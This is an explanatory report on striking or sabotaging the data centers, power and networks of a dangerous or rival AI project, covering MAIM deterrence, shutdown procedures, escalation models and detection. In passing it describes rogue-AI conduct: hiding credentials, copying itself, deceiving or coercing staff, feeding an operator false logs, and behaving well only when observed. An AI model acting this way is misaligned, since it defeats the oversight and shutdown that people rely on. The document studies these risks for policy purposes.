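# Using military force against a superintelligent AI: targets, precedents, escalation and legitimacy

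## What would it mean to use force against an AI?

Using military force against an AI means attacking the equipment it runs on: the data centers that hold its chips, the power plants and cables that supply them, the network links between them, or satellites, if companies start putting AI hardware in orbit. Most discussion of such attacks concerns superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. No public system can do this yet. Some of the literature concerns a lower bar, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

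Two fears drive the discussion. One is that a rival state will build a superintelligence, keep control of it and use it to dominate everyone else. The other is that the superintelligence will go rogue, meaning that it will act outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Other governments can threaten a rival state and bargain with it, because it has territory, leaders and something to lose. With a rogue AI there may be no one to threaten, and an attack helps only if it physically stops or slows the system.

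Loss of control also comes in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, plots twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, with economic impact as a rough proxy, and sorts them into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Hardly anyone would propose bombing a building in response to a deviation. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), written for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, separates loss of control from misuse by a person and from ordinary breakdown, because in the latter two cases a government can find an owner and give an order.

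Force includes kinetic strikes, which destroy targets with missiles, bombs or drones, and sabotage, which is covert or deniable damage to a project by cyber or physical means. A government might choose sabotage because the victim cannot be sure who did it.

Force against an AI can also be pre-emptive or preventive, depending on its timing. If a man in a bar draws back his fist and another man shoves him before the punch lands, the shove is pre-emptive because the attack was already under way. If the second man instead breaks the first man's arm because he has signed up for boxing lessons and the two might quarrel next year, that is preventive. Most proposals for striking an AI project are preventive, since the project has not yet harmed anyone and may be years from being able to. Advocates can reply that a superintelligence might attack as soon as it is able to, so a government that waits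 for signs of an imminent attack would act too late. Whether that reply works depends on how fast AI can improve and how much of the improvement outsiders can see.

### What an AI runs on

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. Its rule of thumb is that the buildings should be less than 10 kilometers apart. Most of the hardware is graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom chips such as Google's TPUs.

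Epoch AI breaks down a site's electricity use into nested layers, which also show what equipment the site contains. The innermost layer is the GPUs. The next is the servers, which add ordinary processors, storage and internal connections. The third adds the switches that connect the servers and the machines that manage the whole system, and the outermost adds lighting, cooling and electrical losses. A failure in an outer layer can idle everything inside it, because chips overheat without cooling and cannot work together on one job without switches.

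All this is hard to conceal. The largest sites draw as much power as small cities and can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Their chillers make them recognizable, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes estimating a site's capacity from satellite images, permits and hardware specifications. Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labor to build.

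A data center also depends on outside electricity, network links and staff. Electricity usually comes from the public grid, but large sites keep backup power, and Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which it kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. If the network links go down, a model can still run, but it can reach only what is inside the building. Staff replace failed parts, refuel generators and control access to the building. If they all left, an AI there would keep running until the fuel ran out or enough parts broke. A government could get staff to switch off the equipment, but a capable AI might deceive or coerce them.

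### Training, running and copying

Developers train a model by feeding huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, changing the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the network's outputs. The finished numbers are the model weights. Running the model, also called inference or serving, means loading the weights onto chips and computing answers from them.

Training a model takes far more computing than using it to answer a question. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and running takes about two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. Training an imaginary model with a trillion weights on twenty trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶, operations. Writing a thousand-token answer would take 2 × 10¹² × 10³,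 or 2 × 10¹⁵, which is some sixty billion times fewer. Serving millions of customers takes a great deal of computing, but running a single copy takes little. Colgan and colleagues conclude that anyone hoping to shut down a dangerous system would have to deal with sites that are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

Training and running AI models also happen in different places. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* explains that training requires large, dense campuses, while companies put capacity for running models in and around cities, where connections are fast. McKinsey expects running models to account for more than half of all AI computing by 2030. One building also doesn't correspond to one AI. Epoch AI cautions that a data center may handle many jobs at once or divide its capacity among several users, so a strike on it could miss much of the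 intended project and hit many other people's work.

An AI can also be copied, because its weights are a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Destroying a data center destroys its chips and any files stored only there, but not a copy in another city. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, most affected cloud customers resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving data, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, while Amazon could not restore what had existed only at two of the sites.

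A strike can reduce the amount of AI in operation more reliably than it can delete a particular AI. How much that helps depends on what makes the AI dangerous. If the danger comes from a vast number of copies doing research around the clock, they need large data center campuses, and destroying one would slow their work. A strike would make little difference if a single copy on a few rented servers is dangerous enough.

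### Who controls the hardware

What a government can do, with or without force, depends mostly on whose soil the chips are on.

On its own territory, a government has legal authority and physical access. Colgan and colleagues set out six steps for the United States, each more disruptive and less precise than the last. First, the developer or deployer notices that something is wrong. It or its cloud provider then disconnects the system and revokes its passwords. Next, the developer shuts down the model. If more is needed, the data center's operator shuts down the facility, and then the authorities compel network companies to cut the facility's links. Finally, the utility cuts the power. Each step can fail in its own way. The AI may hold credentials that no human knows about, copies may already be running on machines the developer does not control, and a single missed network path may leave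 the AI connected.

The study uses a mundane example. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees, while feeding the firm false logs. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted version, so it cannot turn it off. The study concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough in such a case. Court action is the realistic option, and cutting the power is at best a weak backstop. The study deliberately chooses a moderately dangerous system because officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency.

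Armed police or soldiers could speed this up by entering a building whose operator refuses to act or does not answer the phone, and switching off the backup power themselves. Missiles would add almost nothing, because a government that can drive to a building does not need to bomb it. The government may lack clear authority to enter, however, and legislators in several countries have tried to provide it. *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (Scroxton, 2026) reports a bill by two American congressmen for emergency shutdowns of rogue models. An Australian private member's bill of September 2026 would require shutdown mechanisms in certain advanced systems, but it has not become law, according to *AI boom faces regional reality check* (Cowra Guardian, 2026).

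Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals specify who decides but neglect how to carry out the decision. That seems less true of a British amendment that 11 members of Parliament backed in May. It would have made data centers install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government did not endorse it, and in September rejected a similar proposal from the House of Lords. A spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop anyone developing or misusing them abroad. Size is also a problem, because the bill that these amendments would have changed covers independent data centers only if their computing load is at least one megawatt, according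 to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A server with eight top-end AI chips draws roughly ten to fifteen kilowatts, about a hundredth of that.

If the hardware is in a consenting state, a foreign government can take the same steps indirectly. The host can use its own laws, and the foreign government can press any company headquartered in its own country. The United States, for instance, could press Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which all operate data centers in the Gulf. Some states want power over foreign developers before any crisis. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a piece critical of the plan, reports that in October 2026 the British government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and sanction those that refuse. Force would mean foreign police or troops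 acting at the host's invitation, which could help a host that lacks the people or the skill. The invitation removes most of the risk of war between the two states, but it takes time to get, and a host that has staked its economy on the site may be slow to give it.

Most of the strategic literature considers an AI controlled by a hostile state. The options short of force are talks, trade restrictions and spying. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises the United States to keep its technology out of Chinese AI development, to open diplomatic channels on the subject, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Sabotage is the next step up, followed by a kinetic strike. In theory, force adds the most in this case, because the people who could shut the AI down do not want to and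 the attacker has no legal means of making them.

If the hostile state has lost control of its own AI, its leaders have strong reason to shut it down themselves. A warning backed by good evidence might then achieve more than a missile strike, which they could easily mistake for the start of an ordinary war.

Hardware scattered across many countries is the worst case. No single government has authority over it, and there may be no complete list of where it is. If an AI can set itself up on new machines faster than people can detect it, agree on an order and carry it out, Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work. Short of force, governments can ask companies in many countries to revoke credentials and disconnect machines, and can harden the systems they most need to protect. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organization RAND, describes a crisis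 exercise on a cyberattack of this kind. Many participants thought that current capabilities would fall short and that an effective response to a widely spread rogue AI might be nearly impossible. They hoped that faster analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written beforehand would help. Bombing the known sites would leave the unknown ones running. Using force on a large enough scale would mean measures such as detonating a nuclear weapon high above the ground to damage electronics, and Vermeer, also at RAND, finds serious limits and risks in every global option he assesses.

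### Where the idea stands in December 2026

The proposals come from researchers and think tanks. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs, enforced as a last resort by air strikes on data centers that violate it. A later proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), describes a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This is much milder than headlines such as TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* suggest.

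No government appears to have publicly adopted the use of force against a superintelligence as policy. States attacked data centers in 2026, but for the usual reasons of war. Ukraine, for example, struck Russian data centers in retaliation for strikes on its own. Iran's security chief has since threatened AI data centers by name, but *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him predicting a collapse of the American capital market, so his intended target is the US economy.

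## Why might a government attack a rival's AI project?

Some researchers think the race to superintelligence will push governments to attack each other's AI projects. The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls this dynamic Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because neither could survive one.

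### The argument for sabotage

The argument begins with the claim that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could invent and deploy weapons faster than rivals could respond, because its AI scientists and engineers would outclass every human one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, mention missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, though they think the speed of invention matters more than any particular weapon. Eventually the state might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. That would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist it.

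The leading countries are too close together for that now, so the argument depends on a small lead growing. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect this to happen through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the AI research and each generation builds the next. Leads in technology usually shrink as other countries copy the leader, but a recursion could widen the lead because each improvement would speed up the next.

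Recursive self-improvement could also produce a system that escapes the control of the state that built it. People would supervise very little of the process, since the point is to go faster than they can. An escaped system would endanger the builder's allies as well as its enemies, so a government might want to stop a project even if it completely trusted the country running it.

Rivals therefore have a motive for sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they also have the means. Frontier data centers are large, costly to replace, and produce too much heat to be buried easily. Security at most labs was lax when they wrote, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on AI.

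If the leading state expects rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, it may see the bid as a waste of money and not make one. This is a form of deterrence, but it differs from the nuclear kind. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas a saboteur stops a dangerous AI project before anyone finishes it. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM could work even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the leading state only has to expect that someone will sabotage the project.

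A government whose AI project trails a rival's can make itself safer by catching up if it fears domination. If it fears instead that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, catching up adds to the danger, because two projects could then fail instead of one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, and that governments should try to make it more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, calls these claims descriptive and normative MAIM, and complains that some of the responses confuse them. Someone could expect China to sabotage American AI and dread it, or want China to force a slowdown but doubt that it would dare.

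When critics warn that MAIM could start a war by mistake, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates that danger with or without MAIM. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a prediction but a weaker defense of it as a recommendation, because a government that takes the advice and prepares to sabotage its rivals may end up doing so when it would otherwise have done nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that clear thresholds, gradual steps and verification would make sabotage less chaotic than it would be by default.

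### Why promises might not be enough

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the Stanford political scientist James Fearon, gave an influential explanation of why states go to war instead of making a deal. War is wasteful, so there is nearly always some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fight if one of them cannot commit to keeping the bargain, which happens most easily when one side is about to become much stronger.

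Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100. A war would settle it permanently, but each side would suffer losses worth 10. If they fought this year, each would have a 50% chance of winning, so each would expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any split that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war. Next year, one of them will have a new technology that raises its chance of winning to 90%. It will then expect 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves at most 20 for the other.

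The weaker state can get 40 by fighting now or at most 20 by waiting, so it fights. The rising state would gladly promise to take only 55 next year, since a war now would leave it with 40, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to break it. They fight even though neither side is bloodthirsty or misinformed. A payment in advance could make up the difference, but only if the rising state could not take it back later.

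A sole owner of superintelligence would be an extreme case of a rising state. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Delaney considers a way to make such a promise binding. The United States could give its models rules that forbid them to help it overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to create a new AI without this safeguard. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly. China would also need a way to check that the United States was using the model with these rules.

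Delaney points out that the United States might gain little from crushing China even if it could. A confrontation would divert resources from an enormous economic boom and sacrifice trade, and any surviving Chinese missiles would still threaten American cities. This is somewhat reassuring, but it's a guess about a future government's intentions, and the commitment problem arises because a rival can't rely on such guesses.

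When a government attacks a rival's AI project because it fears the AI will go rogue, the cause is a disagreement about the danger, not a commitment problem. The state running the project doesn't want to lose control either, so it has no promise to break. Evidence could in principle settle the disagreement, but a government that strikes is betting that the evidence won't persuade its rival in time.

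### When would a strike pay?

A government that fears for its survival could still decide that a strike isn't worth it. In a toy model of this choice, let q be the chance that the government loses its power if it waits, s the chance that a strike would prevent this, and c the expected loss from striking, including from retaliation, on a scale where losing all power is 1.

Suppose a government that waits has a probability q of losing its power, and count that loss as 1. Its expected loss from waiting is then q. A strike has a probability s of removing this risk, but it harms the government by an amount c whether or not it succeeds. The expected loss from striking is therefore q × (1 − s) + c, so striking is better only if q × s > c. If q = 0.3 and s = 0.5, striking is better only if c is less than 0.15.

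Most of c would come from the risk of a wider war. Suppose a strike does no other harm. If nuclear war is as bad as losing all power, the strike is no longer worthwhile once it raises the chance of nuclear war by more than 15 percentage points. If nuclear war is three times as bad, the limit is 5 points.

Under the same model, a government might have reason to sabotage a project but never to bomb it. A cyberattack with a 10 percent chance of averting the danger has an expected benefit of 0.03, so it is worthwhile if its expected loss is 0.01. Missiles with a 50 percent chance of averting the danger have an expected benefit of 0.15, so they are not worthwhile if their expected loss is 0.2.

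It's easy to overestimate the chance that a strike will avert the danger, because destroying a data center may only delay the rival. If a strike sets the rival back by a year, the government has to use that year well, for example by catching up, negotiating a treaty or working out how to control the AI. Otherwise it faces the same choice a year later, against a rival that is angry and has probably hardened its sites.

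If the government could strike just as effectively next year, it would do better to wait and find out whether the danger is real. But if the rival is dispersing or fortifying its hardware, the chance that a strike succeeds falls every month, which gives the government a reason to strike early, even on poor information.

All these numbers are leaders' beliefs. If leaders come to believe that q is 0.6, the benefit of the strike doubles to 0.3, and a strike with a downside of 0.2 becomes worthwhile, even though only their beliefs have changed. Karl Mueller makes a similar point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Fear that a rival is close to being able to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons in an AI-enabled first strike could motivate a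 preventive attack, even though such a strike may be a fantasy.

Mueller describes three ways a country can prevent attacks on its AI projects, each of which changes a different term in the toy model. Hardening or hiding the facilities lowers s. Threatening retaliation raises c, though it is hard to threaten an attacker who might stay anonymous. Reassuring rivals, for example through transparency or an agreement to share technology, lowers q.

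### How likely is it?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has multiplied three probabilities to try to estimate how likely MAIM is to be correct as a prediction. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is the leader and China the saboteur, but he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. China's expectation matters here even if it is wrong. Chinese spies will probably follow American progress closely, and a recursion would probably take months or years, which is long enough for China to notice. But influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that language models will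 lead to superintelligence.

Given that belief, he gives a 60 percent chance that China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. A failed cyberattack wouldn't count. China has reason to act because it could not trust the United States afterward. But it would fear escalation, it might hope to copy or steal American models, and there may be no obvious moment to act.

If both of those hold, he sees another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. He thinks American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But hawks could win the argument in Washington, American leaders could think China was bluffing, or development could continue in hardened or scattered sites.

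The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 percent. By the same numbers, there is a 30 percent chance that China never comes to expect disempowerment, and a 28 percent chance that it does but carries out no effective attack. In the remaining 17 percent or so, the attacks work but the United States presses on, and two nuclear powers are fighting over AI with neither giving way. On Delaney's figures, this happens in two out of every five cases in which China attacks effectively.

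The 25 percent is the chance that an attack causes a six-month delay and the United States also gives up on building superintelligence alone. He describes it, slightly inaccurately, as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. That chance is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, because he defines an effective attack as one that causes a six-month delay.

Multiplying the three probabilities doesn't require the claims to be independent, though Delaney describes them as largely so. It only requires each probability to be conditional on the earlier claims, as he says it is. In practice, an estimate might not really be conditional. Because it's hard to imagine a world in which China has already attacked, someone estimating what the United States would do in it may fall back on what the United States would do in general.

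He himself notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose the United States would back down 60 percent of the time overall, and China can partly predict when. China attacks 80 percent of the time when the United States would back down and 30 percent of the time when it would not. China still attacks 60 percent of the time overall, but the United States now backs down in 80 percent of those attacks. The final figure rises from 25 percent to about 34 percent.

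Other connections between the claims would lower the estimate. Whatever convinces Beijing that superintelligence means dominance will probably convince Washington too, and an American president who thinks dominance is within reach may be less willing to give it up. If that lowers the chance of backing down to 40 percent, the chance that all three claims hold is about 17 percent. If 70, 60 and 60 percent are only the overall chances of each claim, and nothing is known about how the claims are connected, the chance that all three hold could be anything from zero to 60 percent.

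If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works perfectly, there may be no attacks to observe, because the United States would never race, expecting that China would attack if it did. An outsider would have trouble distinguishing this from a US slowdown driven by the country's own safety concerns, and Delaney observes that American leaders might well give safety as the reason.

### Disputed premises

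One objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja credit to Peter Wildeford and Delaney, is that followers catch up. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. If the gap stays that small, neither country gains a decisive advantage, so neither needs to sabotage the other. The reply is that a recursion could make a gap of months unbridgeable, and that most frontier AI companies plan to attempt one. Their plans are weak evidence that a recursion will work, but Hendrycks and Khoja need only the weaker claim that a state can't stake its security on the companies being wrong.

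A follower that could keep stealing model weights might stay close behind even during a recursion. Delaney doubts this would be enough for China, which has fewer chips to run the stolen models on. In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS gives a different reason to expect followers to have time: human-level AI would not automatically make its owner dominant. The owner would have to find valuable tasks that the AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail to convert capability into power at all. This argument is more persuasive for AGI than for a superintelligence that could do the converting itself.

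Nuclear weapons may be the biggest problem for the argument. Fearon's theory of war supports the case for preventive attack, but he doubts that AI will shift the balance of power far enough for the theory to apply. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defense against one. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use other ways to deliver warheads. If he is right, even a far stronger state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival has less reason to fight now.

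Delaney largely agrees, and thinks even an ingenious attack on the missiles would probably leave dozens of warheads that could still be launched. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, but they don't explain how it would overcome these obstacles. Fearon's argument is stronger on the question of invasion. Nuclear weapons are less help against becoming poor and irrelevant beside a rival whose economy is a hundred times larger, which Delaney also counts as disempowerment. It is much less clear whether a government would risk nuclear war just to avoid irrelevance.

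An attacker must also consider the leader's nuclear weapons. If nuclear deterrence will survive superintelligence, the follower has less need to strike. Even if superintelligence would eventually undermine deterrence, the leader can retaliate now, so a strike is about as dangerous as attacking any other nuclear power.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the leading state would lose its AI program whether it gave the program up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well race. Suppose that success is worth 20 times what the program costs and that sabotage works 90 percent of the time. Racing then returns an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 times its cost. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 percent of the time for the average return to fall below the cost.

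Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the leader races anyway. Hardening its sites would use up money it could have spent on research, and threats tied to an intelligence recursion could steer it toward slower and safer methods. If the leader ignored all of this, its rivals would know that it was belligerent and could consider stronger measures. This is sensible, but it is a large concession, because a determined leader would now be deterred by the prospect of stronger measures, not by the loss of its program. Those measures carry the usual danger that neither side will back down.

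Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, possibly an act of war, and that sabotage is self-defense. Their argument is somewhat persuasive if the leader really is seeking dominance. But a leader that is only trying to cure diseases and make money would not see itself as the aggressor, and it would be the one deciding whether to retaliate.

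Finally, leaders may not believe any of this. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis all question whether governments have the foresight to act against an unprecedented danger. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. That may well be enough for espionage and minor sabotage, but a leader would need to believe the argument much more firmly to order a missile strike on a nuclear power.

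The evidence on Chinese beliefs about AGI is mixed. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) appeared in the Chinese military's newspaper, so at least some people close to the armed forces are thinking about AGI's effect on war. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as messy and still developing. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

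### Would sabotage make the world safer?

Even if the prediction is right, sabotage may not be desirable. Delaney compares three futures. In the first, MAIM leads to nuclear war. In the second, it leads to a negotiated slowdown, which leaves more time to learn how to control superintelligence before the United States and China share its benefits. In the third, China does nothing, and the United States races ahead and dominates the world if it keeps control of what it builds.

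The comparison depends heavily on how much the extra time would help. Suppose that nuclear war and loss of control are equally bad, that any future with a controlled superintelligence is equally good, and that MAIM ends in either war or a slowdown. If the slowdown raises the chance of keeping control from 50 to 70 percent, MAIM is better as long as its chance of causing nuclear war is below about 29 percent. If the slowdown raises the chance only from 80 to 85 percent, the limit is about 6 percent. People who are optimistic about controlling AI should therefore be much more reluctant to support attacking a data center.

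In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the danger of attack is a reason not to race to build superintelligence. The case for the United States racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If so, China has a strong reason to attack before the Americans finish, and that reason grows with the size of the expected advantage. They also argue that racing leaves less time to make the AI controllable, and that the winning government might hold so much power that its own democracy could not restrain it.

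A race need not provoke an attack, however, if the United States understands what superintelligence would mean and China doesn't, or if the United States can finish before anyone notices. Delaney's figures imply a 30 percent chance that China never recognizes the threat. Even then, the risk of losing control of the AI and the risk to democracy would remain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. This makes an agreement much easier to keep, because neither side wants to cheat if verification is good enough.

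Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts more pessimistically, with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and possible pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. When he adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control, cooperation becomes possible. Both his analysis and Katzke and Futerman's suggest that the two governments will find it easier to cooperate if they fear superintelligence itself as well as each other.

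### The CNAS report and the Chinese reply

The United States could also be the country that is behind. *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, considers what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI first. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. One of the nine recommendations in the executive summary is an exercise on intervening against China, but the summary does not mention bombing.

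RAND already runs similar crisis exercises, in which someone plays the National Security Advisor. Testing an intervention on paper could also persuade officials that it's a bad idea.

Stokes's remarks on bombing reached the public mostly through press accounts of the full report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar quotes him as calling missiles and bombs the final option, which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He still took bombing seriously as an option, saying at an online event in September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence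 they would need to justify such actions.

The press accounts also distort the premise. Wilkins writes that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, and TechRadar reports much the same. CNAS explicitly declines to judge whether or when AGI will arrive. To think through the consequences, it supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists.

The Global Times, a Chinese state-run tabloid, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said "China will not let this fantasy succeed." It noted CNAS's close ties to official Washington and warned that the think tank's ideas could become policy. It argued that the global digital order will collapse if governments can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

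The Global Times editorial is awkward for MAIM, even though a tabloid does not speak for the Chinese government. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that rivals will come to accept sabotage as a normal response to a bid for dominance, as they came to accept mutual assured destruction. The editorial treats an attack on data centers as an outrage against civilians, and does not suggest that China would be entitled to carry one out if the United States were ahead. This may be a sincere view, or just a newspaper's routine response to a foreign think tank discussing bombing its country. In either case, an American government that struck Chinese data centers could not count on Beijing to see the attack as a limited act under rules that both sides understood.

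## Could a government know when to strike?

Before attacking a rival's AI project, a government would need evidence that the project had become dangerous. It could look for signs that the rival's AI had passed a capability threshold, such as being able to carry out highly sophisticated cyberattacks, that AI was doing all of the rival's AI research (an "intelligence recursion"), or that the rival had lost control of its AI.

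Even developers have trouble telling when a model has passed a capability threshold. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that capabilities tend to advance together, so a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also become much more capable after training, when people fine-tune it or give it better tools. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors an international halt to frontier AI development, so these are not the complaints of someone who wants AI projects left alone.)

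A recursion may be harder to identify than it sounds, because companies will probably approach it gradually, with AI doing a little more of the research each month. Abecassis compares this to salami slicing, in which an aggressor takes steps so small that none of them seems to justify a response. If a government had threatened to act once AI did all the research, it might have to argue about whether that threshold had been crossed while an engineer still approved the results.

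Loss of control may be the hardest to detect, because the developer might not know about it either. Spies can report on the plans and meetings of a state bidding for dominance, but an AI working against its developers might leave no such trail and might behave well whenever people were watching. Stealing the model would not settle the question, because, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains, a model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether it will disobey an order, and researchers can't yet reliably read its reasoning from them. If the AI had already escaped and begun to do harm, other countries would notice, but they would still have to work out who or what was causing the damage.

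### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see buildings, estimate power use and track many chip purchases. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that supporters of MAIM, the proposed regime of deterrence by sabotage, rely too heavily on the "big three" observables of computing power, chips and data centers. Better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, but they don't appear in satellite images. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were devoting to frontier models.

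Outsiders also can't easily see what a company is using its chips for. If it moved half of them from answering customers' questions to running AI systems that do research, the buildings would look the same and might draw about as much power, though customers might notice slower service.

The atomic bomb was easier to detect than a superintelligence would be. After the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviets had the bomb until they saw more evidence. He expects that superintelligence will leave nothing like fallout to collect, and that people may recognize it only slowly, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence.

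The comparison probably understates the problem. The filters detected a bomb that already worked, but a government trying to prevent a superintelligence needs evidence from an earlier stage, like finding the plant that makes the bomb material. Large data centers are at least as easy to find as such plants, but nearly all of them have ordinary commercial uses.

Spies could supply some of the missing information. Spying may be easier for China than for the United States, because security at American labs has been lax and China's government can watch its own citizens more closely for signs of spying. The United States can study the many models that leading Chinese companies release openly, but this doesn't help with the models they keep private. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, many with several sites, so even a successful spy may learn about only a small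 part of the work.

Spying creates its own dangers. An agent who copies a lab's results to learn how close it is to superintelligence also steals research that could help the agent's own country get there first, and the victim can't tell which was the purpose. A leading state might also plant false information to seem further behind than it is and so avoid sabotage. If its rivals found out, they would have reason to distrust any later reassuring evidence.

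### False alarms and misses

AI Frontiers describes two ways a government could misjudge when to strike. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China is racing to build superintelligence, and sabotage what is really a national cloud computing program. China might then retaliate. Or American spies might fail to notice a powerful new model architecture, and China might build a superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it.

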